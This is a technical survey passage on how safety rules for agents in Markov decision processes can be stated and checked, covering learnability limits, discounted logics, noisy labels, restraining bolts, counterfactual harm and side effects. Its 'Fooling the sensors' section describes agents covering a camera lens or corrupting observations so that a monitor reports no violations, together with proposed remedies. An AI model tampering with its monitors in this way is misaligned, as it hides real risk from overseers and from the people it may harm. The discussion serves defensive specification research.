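| Chance of leaving per step, d | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

Whatever N an algorithm promises, some value of d is too small for it.

To extend the proof to all non-finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues look for a trace whose verdict can still be reversed after any number of steps. For G g, this is {g} {g} {g} …, which satisfies the formula but can turn into a violation. For F g, it is ∅ ∅ ∅ …, which violates the formula but can turn into a success. They label the two MDPs so that waiting in the start state produces the beginning of such a trace, and so that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches the target. Learning to satisfy the formula is then at least as hard as learning to reach the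 target.

They also tested existing learning algorithms on this pair of MDPs, with values of d between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as d fell.

Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility result for safety rules. Their construction amounts to a robot with two parking places, which can stay where it is or move to the other place for good. In one MDP, the robot's current place is perfectly stable and the other has a tiny chance per minute of letting it slide away. In the second MDP, this is reversed. No policy is near-optimal in both, but if the chance of sliding is small enough, the learner's data will probably contain no slides in either. A PAC algorithm would have to return a near-optimal policy with high probability in both MDPs from the same data, which is impossible.

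These results rule out a guarantee that covers all environments. A learner may still find an excellent policy in a particular environment, but it can't determine from the data alone whether it has.

### Setting a deadline

No amount of observation can certify a stay at the desk unless the stay has a time limit. Suppose an engineer wants to be 95% confident that the risk of leaving the desk within n minutes is at most 5%, and observes N minutes without a slip. If pⁿ, the probability of staying for n minutes, were below 0.95, the probability of N minutes without a slip would be below 0.95^(N/n), which falls to 0.05 when N is about 58 times n. Certifying a ten-hour stay therefore takes about 24 days of observation, and certifying a year takes about 58 years.

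The drawback is that a different rule applies, under which a robot that slides off one minute after the deadline has done nothing wrong. Formulas in plain LTL also become long, since "g for 100 steps" needs 100 terms, although Yang and colleagues mention more compact languages. Some distinctions also disappear. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that "infinitely often p" and "eventually always p" both mean "p holds at the end" on a finite trace.

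### Knowing more about the transitions

A designer who wants to keep the rule without a time limit can add assumptions to the world model instead. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. If the robot stays at the desk for 3,000 minutes, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that it can never slide off. But if the true probability of sliding off is 10⁻⁶, the engineer will report a risk of 0 when the risk is 1.

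Knowing which transitions are possible is not enough to determine the risk. Suppose the robot waits at a crossing until it finds a gap in the traffic. Each minute, it gets across with probability 0.002 and a car hits it with probability 0.001, so its risk of being hit before it gets across is 0.001/(0.002 + 0.001), or one third. Swapping the two probabilities raises the risk to two thirds. Dividing the probabilities in both models by a thousand makes the models a thousand times closer together but leaves both risks unchanged. The accuracy that a learner needs therefore depends on how long the robot may have to wait.

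*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) proves that the estimated risk is off by at most 3α if the model contains no impossible transitions and its probabilities are accurate to within α/(|S|T), where |S| is the number of states and T is a recurrence time. In a finite MDP with a policy that depends only on the current state, every run almost surely settles into a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps after which a run has visited every state in such a set twice, with probability at least 1 − α.

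If T is known, this gives a PAC algorithm. It assumes that any action tried fewer than k times in a state leads to certain success, so the policy that looks best keeps trying unfamiliar actions. The algorithm stops when all actions in the states that this policy can reach within T steps are familiar. With probability at least 1 − β, the final policy is within 6α of the best.

In one of their tests, an agent on a small grid had to visit two cells repeatedly without falling into a trap. Combined with the automaton for the rule, the grid gave 12 states, four actions and a recurrence time of 19. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, their theorem requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state. A computer completed these in about 40 minutes, and the learned policy was optimal in every run they observed. They suspect that far fewer tries would be enough, but a physical robot probably could not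 use the guarantee as it stands.

Another result in the paper lets a designer who doesn't know T calculate an upper limit from the smallest positive transition probability. In this grid, that probability is 0.2, and the limit is about 22 billion steps instead of 19 steps. A minimum probability is therefore enough in theory, but the guarantee it provides may be useless in practice.

These assumptions leave φ unchanged. Engineers who disagree about the minimum probability still use the same rule, and their disagreement affects the risk they calculate, as it should. An algorithm can also run without these assumptions and report the accuracy it has reached when its time runs out. Yang and colleagues note that in the worst case the reported margin of error is 1, which means the result guarantees nothing.

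### Rules that fade with time

Geometric LTL, proposed by Littman and colleagues, changes the meaning of the temporal operators instead. Each operator expires at a random moment. Let μ be the chance per step that "always" stays in force, and let x be the probability that a robot at the desk satisfies this version of G g. With probability 1 − μ, the operator expires now and the robot has succeeded. Otherwise, the robot stays at the desk for another minute with probability p and is back where it started, or slides off and fails. So

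x = (1 − μ) + μpx, which gives x = (1 − μ)/(1 − μp).

(Littman and colleagues use μ for the chance of staying in force in some places and for the chance of expiring in others, so readers should not combine formulas from different parts of their paper.)

For μ = 0.9, x falls only from 1 to 0.917 when p falls from 1 to 0.99, instead of to 0 as under ordinary LTL. The protection weakens as μ approaches 1:

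| μ | Average number of readings checked | x for p = 0.99 | x for p = 1 − 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.917 | 0.99999 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.503 | 0.9999 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.999 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

The formula also gives the expected discounted return, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a reward of 1 per minute at the desk with γ = μ, so the simulation lemma applies.

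Alur and colleagues (2023) study discounted LTL, which scores each trace instead of using random expiry. With a discount factor λ, "always g" scores 1 − λⁿ if g first fails at moment n, and 1 if it never fails. "Eventually g" scores λⁿ if g first holds at moment n. For "always at the desk" with λ = 0.99, a robot that leaves after 100 minutes scores 0.63, and one that leaves after 500 minutes scores 0.993. PAC algorithms exist for this logic. Alur and colleagues prefer it to geometric LTL, whose meaning they consider unclear when one temporal operator contains another.

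Neither logic gives a yes-or-no verdict on a trace. Under discounted LTL, two people can still agree on every score, but it no longer defines a set of acceptable traces. The scores can also be odd. No trace satisfies the contradiction "always g, and eventually not g" in ordinary LTL, but under discounted LTL with λ = 0.99, an agent can score almost 0.5 on it by keeping g true for 69 steps and then making it false.

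### Do deadlines and discounts depend on the world?

A time limit can depend only on what people want. If the robot parks overnight for ten hours, its owner may care about exactly 600 minutes, and engineers can all use that number whatever they believe about p. But when μ or a deadline replaces a rule that has no time limit, the choice of value depends on the world model.

Take the delivery rule (¬h) U g with an "until" that expires. The robot now succeeds only if it avoids the hazard and arrives before the operator expires. Its chance of success is (1 − q)³μ³ on the short route and (1 − c)μ⁸ on the long one. Under M2, the long route is much safer, but with μ = 0.9, the chances of success are 0.625 on the short route and 0.422 on the long one, so the robot takes the short route. It prefers the long route only if

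μ⁵ > (1 − q)³/(1 − c),

which under M2 means that μ must be above 0.974. If q is 0.01 and c is 0.02, the long route is still the safer one, but μ must be above 0.998. The designer has to know q and c to choose μ, which is the same trouble as with the penalty r in the reward.

Methods that translate LTL formulas into rewards have the same dependence. In their earlier paper, Alur and colleagues describe several that preserve the best policies only if a parameter similar to μ is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities. They report that in practice people pick a large default value. That makes a wrong choice of route less likely, but it also makes the result more sensitive to errors in the model (see the table for μ).

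A fixed 20-minute deadline keeps the yes-or-no verdict and avoids the distortion here because both routes fit within it. But if traffic could hold the robot up at the crossing for 15 minutes, some safe trips on the long route would miss the deadline. The engineers would then have to estimate the delays to find out how often the deadline rejects trips they both consider acceptable.

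## Who decides whether a proposition is true?

A monitor evaluates a trip correctly only if it receives the correct labels. When the robot slides into the ditch, a camera, a tilt sensor or a person watching has to report that h is true, and any of them can be wrong. Engineers who share φ therefore also need a way to agree on what happened.

### Rules about commands and rules about outcomes

Some labels need almost no interpretation. The controller of the water tank had to keep the valve at each setting for at least three seconds, which can be checked from a log of its commands. The rule against overflowing is harder to check because it depends on the water itself. If the level gauge sticks at 80 litres, the tank can overflow while the log looks normal.

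Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, distinguish specifications over inputs and outputs from specifications over inputs and outcomes. A verifier can check a rule about inputs and outputs without a world model, but needs one to work out what an output will lead to. They also want to allow predicates about things that nobody observes, such as how a group of wise people would have judged an outcome. One of their hard cases is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts outside the conversation, and people disagree in borderline cases about whether anyone was harmed.

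This doesn't quite contradict the claim that φ needs no world model, because anyone who has the full sequence of states can still compute the verdict without probabilities. A planner needs a world model before the trip because the states haven't occurred yet. An observer also needs one after the trip if the sensors don't reveal the states.

### Two engineers and one alarm

Suppose the robot carries an alarm that detects an entry into the hazard with probability 0.9 and sounds falsely on 5% of trips without an entry. Two engineers agree on these figures but have different models of a new route. Anna's model gives an entry a probability of 0.01 per trip, and Ben's gives it 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an entry after an alarm is

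P(h | alarm) = 0.9 · P(h) / (0.9 · P(h) + 0.05 · (1 − P(h))).

| Probability that the robot entered the hazard | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| After a trip without an alarm | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| After one alarm | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| After alarms from two independent devices | 0.77 | 0.99 |

After one alarm, Anna thinks the robot has probably followed the rule so far, and Ben thinks it has probably broken it. They still accept the same traces, but because their models differ, they now disagree about which trace has occurred as well as about the future.

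This has a limited effect on the robot's next move under the rule (¬h) U g. If the robot has already been in the hazard, the trip is unacceptable whatever it does next, so only the possibility that it hasn't can favour one action over another. The effect is greater for rules that require a response. For example, if the robot must return for inspection whenever it has probably been in the hazard, Anna would let it carry on and Ben would call it back.

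Anna expects an alarm on 5.9% of trips and Ben on 22%, so a few hundred trips would show whose model is more accurate, provided that both trust the alarm. But if the alarm sounds on 22% of trips, Anna can keep her estimate of 1% by concluding that the false-alarm rate is 21% rather than 5%. Counting more alarms can't show whether the route is dangerous or the alarm is bad, so somebody has to check some of the trips in another way, for example by looking for wheel tracks in the ditch.

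*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to turn sensor readings into probabilities for each proposition. In its example, a robot looks for coffee on a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The robot's sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a machine. When the sensor fires, the probability that the robot has found coffee is only 0.65, because so few cells have a machine. The paper takes the prior probabilities from how often each proposition occurs in the environment, so even the labels depend on an estimate of what the world is like.

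### What a wrong label does to the monitor

The simplest approach is to treat every reading as true, but then one false reading is enough to mark a whole trip "violated", because the monitor never leaves that state. If the alarm gave a false reading in 5% of minutes, 34% of clean eight-minute trips would be marked "violated".

A more careful monitor keeps a probability for each of its states and updates these after every reading. This works if the errors are independent. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where they aren't. A mining robot that can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite digs in a cell to which it assigns a 30% chance of containing gold. If it treats each dig as new evidence, its estimate that it has found gold rises to 51% after the second dig and 97% after the tenth. The true figure stays at 30%,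 because digging again doesn't change whether the cell contains gold. Robots trained with this method repeatedly dug in the same cell.

In another simulation, an agent had to clean a kitchen before leaving the house. It often stayed in the foyer while its estimated probability that the chores were already done rose. A third agent had to drive past a traffic light with only a forward-facing camera. When it treated its labels as certain, it often reversed through the red light, because it couldn't see the colour while reversing and got through the junction sooner.

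Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state pairs an environment state with a monitor state. Planning with unreliable labels therefore has the difficulties of planning in a POMDP, even when the planner has the exact formula and transition probabilities.

Li and colleagues' best method trains a neural network to estimate the monitor's state from the whole history, so that the network can learn which errors occur together. In every environment, agents using it performed nearly as well as an agent with perfect labels. But they trained the network on 2,000 episodes per environment with the correct monitor states attached, and the agents received the true rewards during training. They also warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn from, which matters for safety rules because the rare transitions are usually the violations.

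Parac and colleagues study a harder version in which the agent doesn't know the automaton either and has to learn it from noisy labels. In simulated tasks, their agent did about as well as agents with a handwritten automaton and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network to remember the past. But it always knew for certain whether an episode had ended and whether it had succeeded. Parac and colleagues consider this reasonable when a human supervisor can judge the result accurately. A parcel's recipient can judge whether it arrived, but a supervisor can't reliably judge whether the robot entered a hazard if nobody saw it happen.

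### Restraining bolts

One approach is to let the authority that restrains the agent decide, using its own sensors. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) take this approach in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, named after the device that droid owners in *Star Wars* use to limit what a droid can do. The agent and the authority observe different features of the same world. The authority writes its rules in temporal logic over finite traces, using only its own features, and has no model of the agent or of how the world works.

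At each step, the agent acts and the world changes. The bolt reads its features, advances the automaton for its rule, and sends the agent the automaton's new state, along with a reward if the trace so far satisfies the rule. The agent uses the automaton's state and its own features to choose the next action, but never receives the bolt's features.

In one experiment, a simulated robot served drinks and snacks at a party. Its own features covered its position and the locations of people and items. The bolt also had data on each guest's identity, age and what they had received. The bolt's rule required that each guest get exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors get no alcohol. After about a minute of simulation, the robot had learned a policy that satisfied the rule, although it could not perceive anyone's age.

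The same bolt can restrain different agents. In the video game Breakout, one agent could only move its paddle and another could also shoot. Under the same rule, both learned to remove the columns of bricks from left to right. This is close to the ideal, a standard that people can write without knowing how the agent or the world works.

According to De Giacomo and colleagues' main theorem, an ordinary learning algorithm can find a policy that maximises the sum of the agent's own rewards and the bolt's. If the agent gets more reward from breaking the rule than the bolt gives for keeping it, the best policy breaks the rule, so the bolt's designer has to know at least the order of magnitude of the agent's rewards. De Giacomo and colleagues state that they do not guarantee that the agent satisfies the rule, during training or afterwards, and the rule may even be impossible for that agent to satisfy.

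Only the world links the agent's features to the bolt's. This is enough for learning, because the agent can try an action and see what the bolt returns. But proving that a policy satisfies the rule requires a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's features, even though the authority wrote the rule without a world model.

The proof also assumes that, given the agent's features and the automaton's state, the bolt's current features don't help to predict what happens next. The paper doesn't establish this, and it can be false at the party, because a guest who is a minor at one step is still a minor at the next. The robot can learn which seats should not get beer if the guests always sit in the same places, but if they swap seats every evening, its features don't reveal where the minors are, and it may find out only by serving one of them.

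### Fooling the sensors

A bolt rewards the agent for what the bolt's sensors report. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the problem this creates for very capable agents. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. They argued that an agent that maximises reward would use the box, and so would an agent whose goal is a pattern in its observations. Of the four types they compared, only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment had no reason to use it.

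A planner can do something similar without being very capable. Suppose a camera determines whether h is true, the robot can cover the lens in one minute, and M2 is the correct model. If the tolerance applies to the violations that the camera reports, the linear program from the planning example sends the robot along the short route on every trip, instead of a quarter of them, and has it cover the lens on 65% of all trips. The mean time falls from 6.8 minutes to 3.65. The reported risk is 5%, just within the tolerance, but the actual risk is 14%.

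Collecting more data doesn't solve this. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories: in one, a variable means "harm occurred", and in the other, it means "harm was recorded". As long as the recording works, both theories fit every observation equally well, so their relative weights never change. If they start at 50% each, they stay there after a million trips. Now suppose the robot covers the lens and slides into the ditch. The wheel sensors show that it is stuck, but the record shows no harm. If the first theory gave this record a probability of 1% and the second gave it 99%, the weight of the first theory, the one people intended, falls to 1%.

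The proposed partial remedy uses the cautious check described earlier, which takes the highest estimate of harm among all sufficiently plausible theories. With a strict enough setting, both theories probably stay in that set until the recording first fails. If the intended theory also counts tampering as harm, the check can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the intended theory may lose so much weight that the check no longer includes it.

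In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed defining the agent's goal over the world state it infers instead of over its observations. A robot that understands what a lens cover does then gains nothing from covering its lens, because it still infers that it may be in a ditch. But the designer has to describe a ditch before the agent has learned its model, in a way that the agent can later match to that model. Hibbard acknowledged that such a description contains assumptions about the environment, so the method can't work in every environment.

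If the labels come from observations, everyone can agree on whether the robot followed the rule, but the robot may be able to satisfy the rule by corrupting the observations. If the labels come from inferred states, the answer depends on the model used to infer them. For example, when the robot takes the short route with the lens covered and there is no other evidence, the probability that it broke the rule is 3% under M1 and 14% under M2.

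Inference also doesn't remove every incentive to cheat. In the method of Parac and colleagues, the agent earns a reward whenever its estimated probability of success goes up. It would therefore be rewarded for an action that raises the estimate without making success more likely, such as digging in the same cell again. Designers can avoid this by having the agent use its current model to compare how its actions would affect the world, and by not rewarding it for what it will later believe.

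### When the model's vocabulary changes

A rule about inferred states can also stop applying when the agent replaces its model. Suppose the robot's first map consists of cells, one of which is called "ditch". Engineers then install a model that describes the ground by height, temperature and friction. The new model predicts the robot's movements more accurately but has no state called "ditch", so the old labelling doesn't apply. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this situation. An agent can't plan for a goal until somebody has translated the goal into the terms of its new model.

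De Blanc suggests finding a translation between the states of the two models that makes the models behave as similarly as possible, then using it to transfer the goal. For the robot, a low place that it can slide into but not climb out of would probably get the label h. The method is sensible when the new model is a more detailed version of the old one. But it makes the meaning of h depend on the transition probabilities, so engineers who believe in different world models could end up with different labellings. It also can't distinguish places that behave alike. If the robot enters a ditch and a fenced parking bay from the same path with the same probability, and can't leave either unaided, the dynamics don't show which was the hazard.

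Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that this difficulty applies to human values in general. People care about things in their own models of the world, including many they never observe directly, and another model may have no variables for those things. The rule "never frighten a passer-by", for example, depends on fear, but a model of positions and speeds might predict perfectly how people step aside without representing fear. Improving those predictions would not necessarily add a representation of fear.

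Who decides matters more for some propositions than for others. Engineers can probably recognise an overflowing tank in any world model detailed enough to be useful, and they can check by measuring the water. For "harm" or "fear", they may have no independent measurement, and they may disagree about the concept even if they know all the physical facts.

### Learned labels, audits and protected sensors

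If nobody can define a proposition explicitly, a designer can train a classifier to recognise it from examples. Dalrymple and colleagues include specifications that combine logic with such learned predicates. Everyone who uses the same classifier gets the same label, so in that sense the labelling is shared again. Classifiers are also becoming easier to obtain. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, could label scenes from their traffic-light simulation almost as usefully as a network trained for that purpose.

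Problems arise when a planner optimises against the classifier. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of icy cells because snow covers them. A planner that avoids every cell labelled "ice" will cross ice only where the classifier has missed it. The robot will keep sliding, but the monitor will report no violations.

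An audit can catch such errors if it samples the right situations. If people check 300 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but only for the kind of situation they sampled. They should therefore sample from the trips the robot makes under its current policy, and check again whenever the policy changes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to find cases in which two candidate specifications differ. This could show engineers where their labellings conflict before the robot encounters those cases.

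Sometimes a designer can avoid the difficult label. Dalrymple and colleagues note that one can define safety for a whole self-driving car without defining when its object detector is correct. A rule against collisions needs a reliable record of impacts, which is much easier to get than a perfect definition of a pedestrian.

Recent research only partly relaxes the assumption that labels are known. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a method for training one agent on many temporal-logic tasks, assumes that the designer knows the predicates in advance and leaves learned labellings to future work. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) instead removes the need for the agent to see the automaton, whose state a restraining bolt would supply. The agent learns to predict its progress through the formula, and if its predictions are accurate enough, what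 it learns is equivalent to the automaton's state.

According to *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), much of the literature assumes that the formula is given and that its propositions are observable, perfectly or with some noise. The paper's method drops both assumptions and learns an automaton from raw observations such as images. This is useful for an agent that has to discover a task's structure, but less useful for two engineers who want a common standard, because they would have to work out what the learned symbols mean before they could agree to them.

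Protected sensors deal with tampering more directly. Dalrymple and colleagues describe hardware guaranteed to reveal failure or interference, which erases its private keys when someone tampers with it. A valid signature on a camera image would then be good evidence that the camera was intact. But the robot could still park behind a van or choose a road without cameras, so authentic images would not show what it did.

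A designer can close that gap by setting h to true whenever the camera lacks a clear view of the robot. Covering the lens then counts as a violation. Engineers can agree on every verdict because the rule now concerns what the camera recorded. But the monitor also rejects safe trips that the camera couldn't see, and in thick fog the robot would have to stay at the depot.

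## Which safety requirements cannot be judged without a world model?

Even if Anna and Ben have perfect sensors and agree on every label, they can give opposite verdicts on the same trip if the requirement concerns what the robot could have done as well as what it did.

Suppose the desk is in a storeroom with only one door, and the requirement is that the robot can always return to its base. In Anna's model, the robot can open the door from either side. In Ben's model, the door locks behind the robot, which then needs a key to get out.

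| Trip without a key | Anna's verdict | Ben's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stays at its base | acceptable | acceptable |
| It goes through the door and parks at the desk | acceptable | unacceptable |
| It goes through the door and comes back out | acceptable | cannot happen |

Both engineers read the same trace, {base} ∅ {door} {desk} {desk} …, when the robot parks at the desk. An LTL formula either accepts this trace or rejects it, so it gives the wrong verdict under one of the two models. A more complicated formula doesn't help, because every set of traces either contains this trace or doesn't.

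### Possible futures

Computation tree logic (CTL) can state the requirement because its formulas describe a tree of possible futures instead of a single sequence. In CTL, every temporal operator follows a path quantifier, either A for "on every path from here" or E for "on at least one path from here". A path through an MDP is a sequence of states in which each step has a positive probability under some action. So EF base holds in a state if the robot could reach its base from there with suitable actions and enough luck. AG EF base holds in a state if EF base holds in every state the robot could reach from there.

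AG EF base is too strict here. In Ben's model it fails even for a robot that stays at its base, because a path through the door exists. The engineers need G EF base, a formula in the larger logic CTL*, which means that EF base holds in every state the robot actually visits. The trace shows which states the robot visits, but only the transitions in P determine whether EF base holds in the storeroom.

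EF base depends only on which transitions are possible. Two engineers give the same verdict if one thinks the door opens on 20% of tries and the other thinks 90%, but they disagree if one thinks it never opens and the other thinks it opens once in a million tries. By the bound given earlier, two models that differ by one in a million per step can differ by at most 0.00001 in the risk of breaking a ten-minute trace rule. But if the robot parks in the storeroom, its risk of breaking G EF base is 1 in the model where the door never opens and 0 in the other, however short the trip is.

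### A probability inside the formula

A door that opens once in a million tries can satisfy an E formula, but few people would be satisfied with it. Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces A and E with probability thresholds. For example, P≥0.95[F base] holds in a state if the robot will return to base from that state with probability at least 0.95. In an MDP this probability depends on the policy, so here it means the highest probability that any policy can achieve.

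A threshold at the front of a trace formula changes nothing, since P≥0.95[φ] is the same condition as a risk of at most δ = 0.05. It matters when it sits under another operator, as in "whenever the robot goes in through the door, it could return from there with a probability of at least 0.95". Suppose the storeroom has an exit button, and the first press either opens the door or jams the button for the rest of the trip. Anna thinks the button works with probability 0.97, and Ben thinks 0.93. On every trip, the robot enters and then tries to leave.

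| Requirement | Risk for Anna | Risk for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| On going in, the robot could return with probability at least 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot does return | 0.03 | 0.07 |

With δ = 0.05, Anna permits the plan and Ben forbids it under either requirement. If the requirement is that the robot returns, they agree afterwards about which trips violated it. If the threshold is inside the formula, Ben counts even the successful trips as violations. When the robot enters the storeroom on only half its trips, the risk of not returning falls to 0.015 in Anna's model and 0.035 in Ben's, so both permit the plan under the requirement to return. With the threshold inside the formula, Ben still finds a violation on half the trips.

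Some designers will still want to apply the threshold after the robot has picked a route, rather than to the whole plan, because this rules out plans like the random one computed earlier. That plan met the tolerance on average, but not on the trips when the robot picked the short route.

### Modal tasks

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, by Skalse and Abate, calls such requirements modal, because they concern what is possible. The paper defines a modal reward as a function R(s, a, τ) of the state, the action and the whole transition function τ, which is the world model. One example gives +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which the agent can't get back to the start.

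In any single environment, an ordinary Markovian reward can replace a modal one, because the designer can fix τ and write down the resulting numbers. But no ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on τ never affects the ranking. This follows almost directly from the paper's definitions, so the more interesting question is whether natural requirements depend on τ in a way that affects the ranking.

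In the locked door example, the policies "park at the desk" and "stay at the base" each produce the same run in Anna's model as in Ben's, so any ordinary reward ranks the two policies the same way in both models. The modal reward, with the desk as the goal, favours parking at the desk in Anna's model and staying at the base in Ben's. To imitate this with an ordinary reward, a designer would have to list every state from which the robot can get back, which a learning agent is normally supposed to find out for itself.

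Skalse and Abate see a practical use for modal requirements when engineers train an agent in an imperfect simulator. An agent that avoids states where things could quickly go wrong has some margin for error if the simulator understates the danger.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) requires that an exploring robot, if recalled at a random moment, can get home with at least a chosen probability, averaged over a belief about world models. The belief is therefore part of the requirement. The robot must also have one return plan for all the models. Suppose the storeroom has two exits, one leading home and one to a dead end, and Anna and Ben disagree about which is which. Both would say that the robot can return, but a robot that gives their models equal weight has only a 50% chance of getting home.

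Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they use a stricter test that is easier to compute. They plan with the average of the models and subtract a correction for how far the models differ. If the belief in Ben's lock is 0.1, the robot can get out of the storeroom with probability 0.9, but the test gives a value of only 0.8. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives similar guarantees with less computation.

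### Causing harm

Dalrymple and colleagues also want safety specifications to cover counterfactual queries. "Never cause harm" is an obvious example, because judging whether an agent caused harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from the others. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and there is a default utility, roughly what the person could expect. An event harms someone if the outcome's utility is below the default and the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The harm is strict if the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome.

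In the paper's main example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The manufacturer's standard allows a driver ten seconds to take over, but the car would crash in eight, so it steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Hitting the fence has utility 0.5, a collision 0, and no injury 1, which is also the default utility. The manufacturer's model contains two options, hitting the fence and doing nothing. In this model the car harmed Bob, because the test for causation may hold fixed the fact that no collision took place, and he would then have been unhurt if the car had not hit the fence. But the harm was not strict, because doing nothing would actually have led to the collision. Bob's model adds a third option, alerting him, after which he would have swerved around the obstacle, so in his model the harm was strict.

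Both sides accept the same record of events. Beckers and his co-authors claim only to show exactly where the two sides disagree, not to settle the dispute. Part of the disagreement may be about values, because people can choose different defaults. A waiter who gets no tip has arguably suffered harm in the United States, where he can count on one, but not in a country where nobody tips. A written rule can fix the default, just as it can fix a tolerance, but whether Bob would have swerved in time is a question about the world.

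*Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, instead compares the outcome with that of a default action. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine and triggers a rare allergic reaction has harmed the patient, although prescribing it was the obvious default. Richens and his co-authors reply that the rival definition classifies harmless cases as harmful because it allows too much freedom in choosing which facts to hold fixed.

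Even complete agreement on P does not settle such questions. Suppose both engineers accept M2, and the robot has an accident at the road crossing on the long route. Would it have slid off the short route that day? M2 gives the two routes risks of 0.02 and 0.1426, but doesn't determine whether the same conditions cause both kinds of accident. The answer is certainly yes if every crossing accident happens on a freezing day when the robot would also have slid, and certainly no if they happen only on mild days when it would not have. Both cases fit M2 exactly, and data from more trips can't distinguish them, because each trip shows the outcome of only one route. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) computes bounds that hold for every causal model compatible with an interval MDP. In this example, with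 each route treated as one step, such bounds can't be narrower than 0 to 1.

### Side effects

An agent should also not disturb its surroundings more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure disturbance by what the agent can no longer reach. In the simplest version, R(x; y) is the highest probability with which any policy gets from state x to state y. The penalty in state s is then

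(1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all states y, and s′ is a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. On a map of ten places, three of them behind the door, a robot in the storeroom gets a penalty of 0 in Anna's model. In Ben's model it has lost access to seven places and gets 0.7.

Both R and the baseline depend on the world model, the baseline because it is a counterfactual. In one test environment, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because that state can't be reached once the sushi is eaten. A baseline of inaction removes this incentive, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it gives an agent that is rewarded for saving a vase from the belt a reason to put the vase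 back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and her co-authors avoid both problems in their tests by using as the baseline what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Reachability measures use a penalty because a strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would stop an agent from breaking eggs for an omelette. The designer then has to weigh the penalty against the task, so the measure no longer gives a yes-or-no result. A related measure, attainable utility, tracks how well the agent could still pursue various other goals instead of which states it could still reach. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), such measures are limited to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because they require observable states.

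### Comparing several trips

Suppose someone watching the street must not be able to tell from the robot's route whether it carries medicine or mail. This requirement is a hyperproperty, meaning that it relates several executions to each other, so no single trip can satisfy or break it.

Judging trips that have already happened may not require a world model. *HypRL* (2025), a method for learning policies under such requirements, evaluates each formula on a tuple of traces, much as LTL evaluates a formula on one. But the privacy requirement covers all the trips the robot might make and how often it makes them. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between the two routes when it carries mail, and takes the short route with medicine unless there is ice. If there is ice on half of all days, it uses each route half the time with either load, so the route reveals nothing about the load to a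 watcher who can't see the ice. If there is ice on 10% of days, it takes the short route on 90% of medicine trips and 50% of mail trips, so the same policy no longer meets the requirement.

*Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) introduces a logic that can compare policies as well as traces. The paper shows that no algorithm can check every formula in the logic, but provides methods for proving or refuting some of them.

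### Rules with assumptions

Many rules require something only if the environment behaves as assumed. For example, "if the traffic light keeps turning green, the robot must reach the desk" is written G F green → F g, where g means the robot is at the desk. Specifications in GR(1), a widely used format, have the same form, with assumptions implying guarantees. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes the assumptions as the expected behaviour of the environment and the guarantees as the required behaviour of the system.

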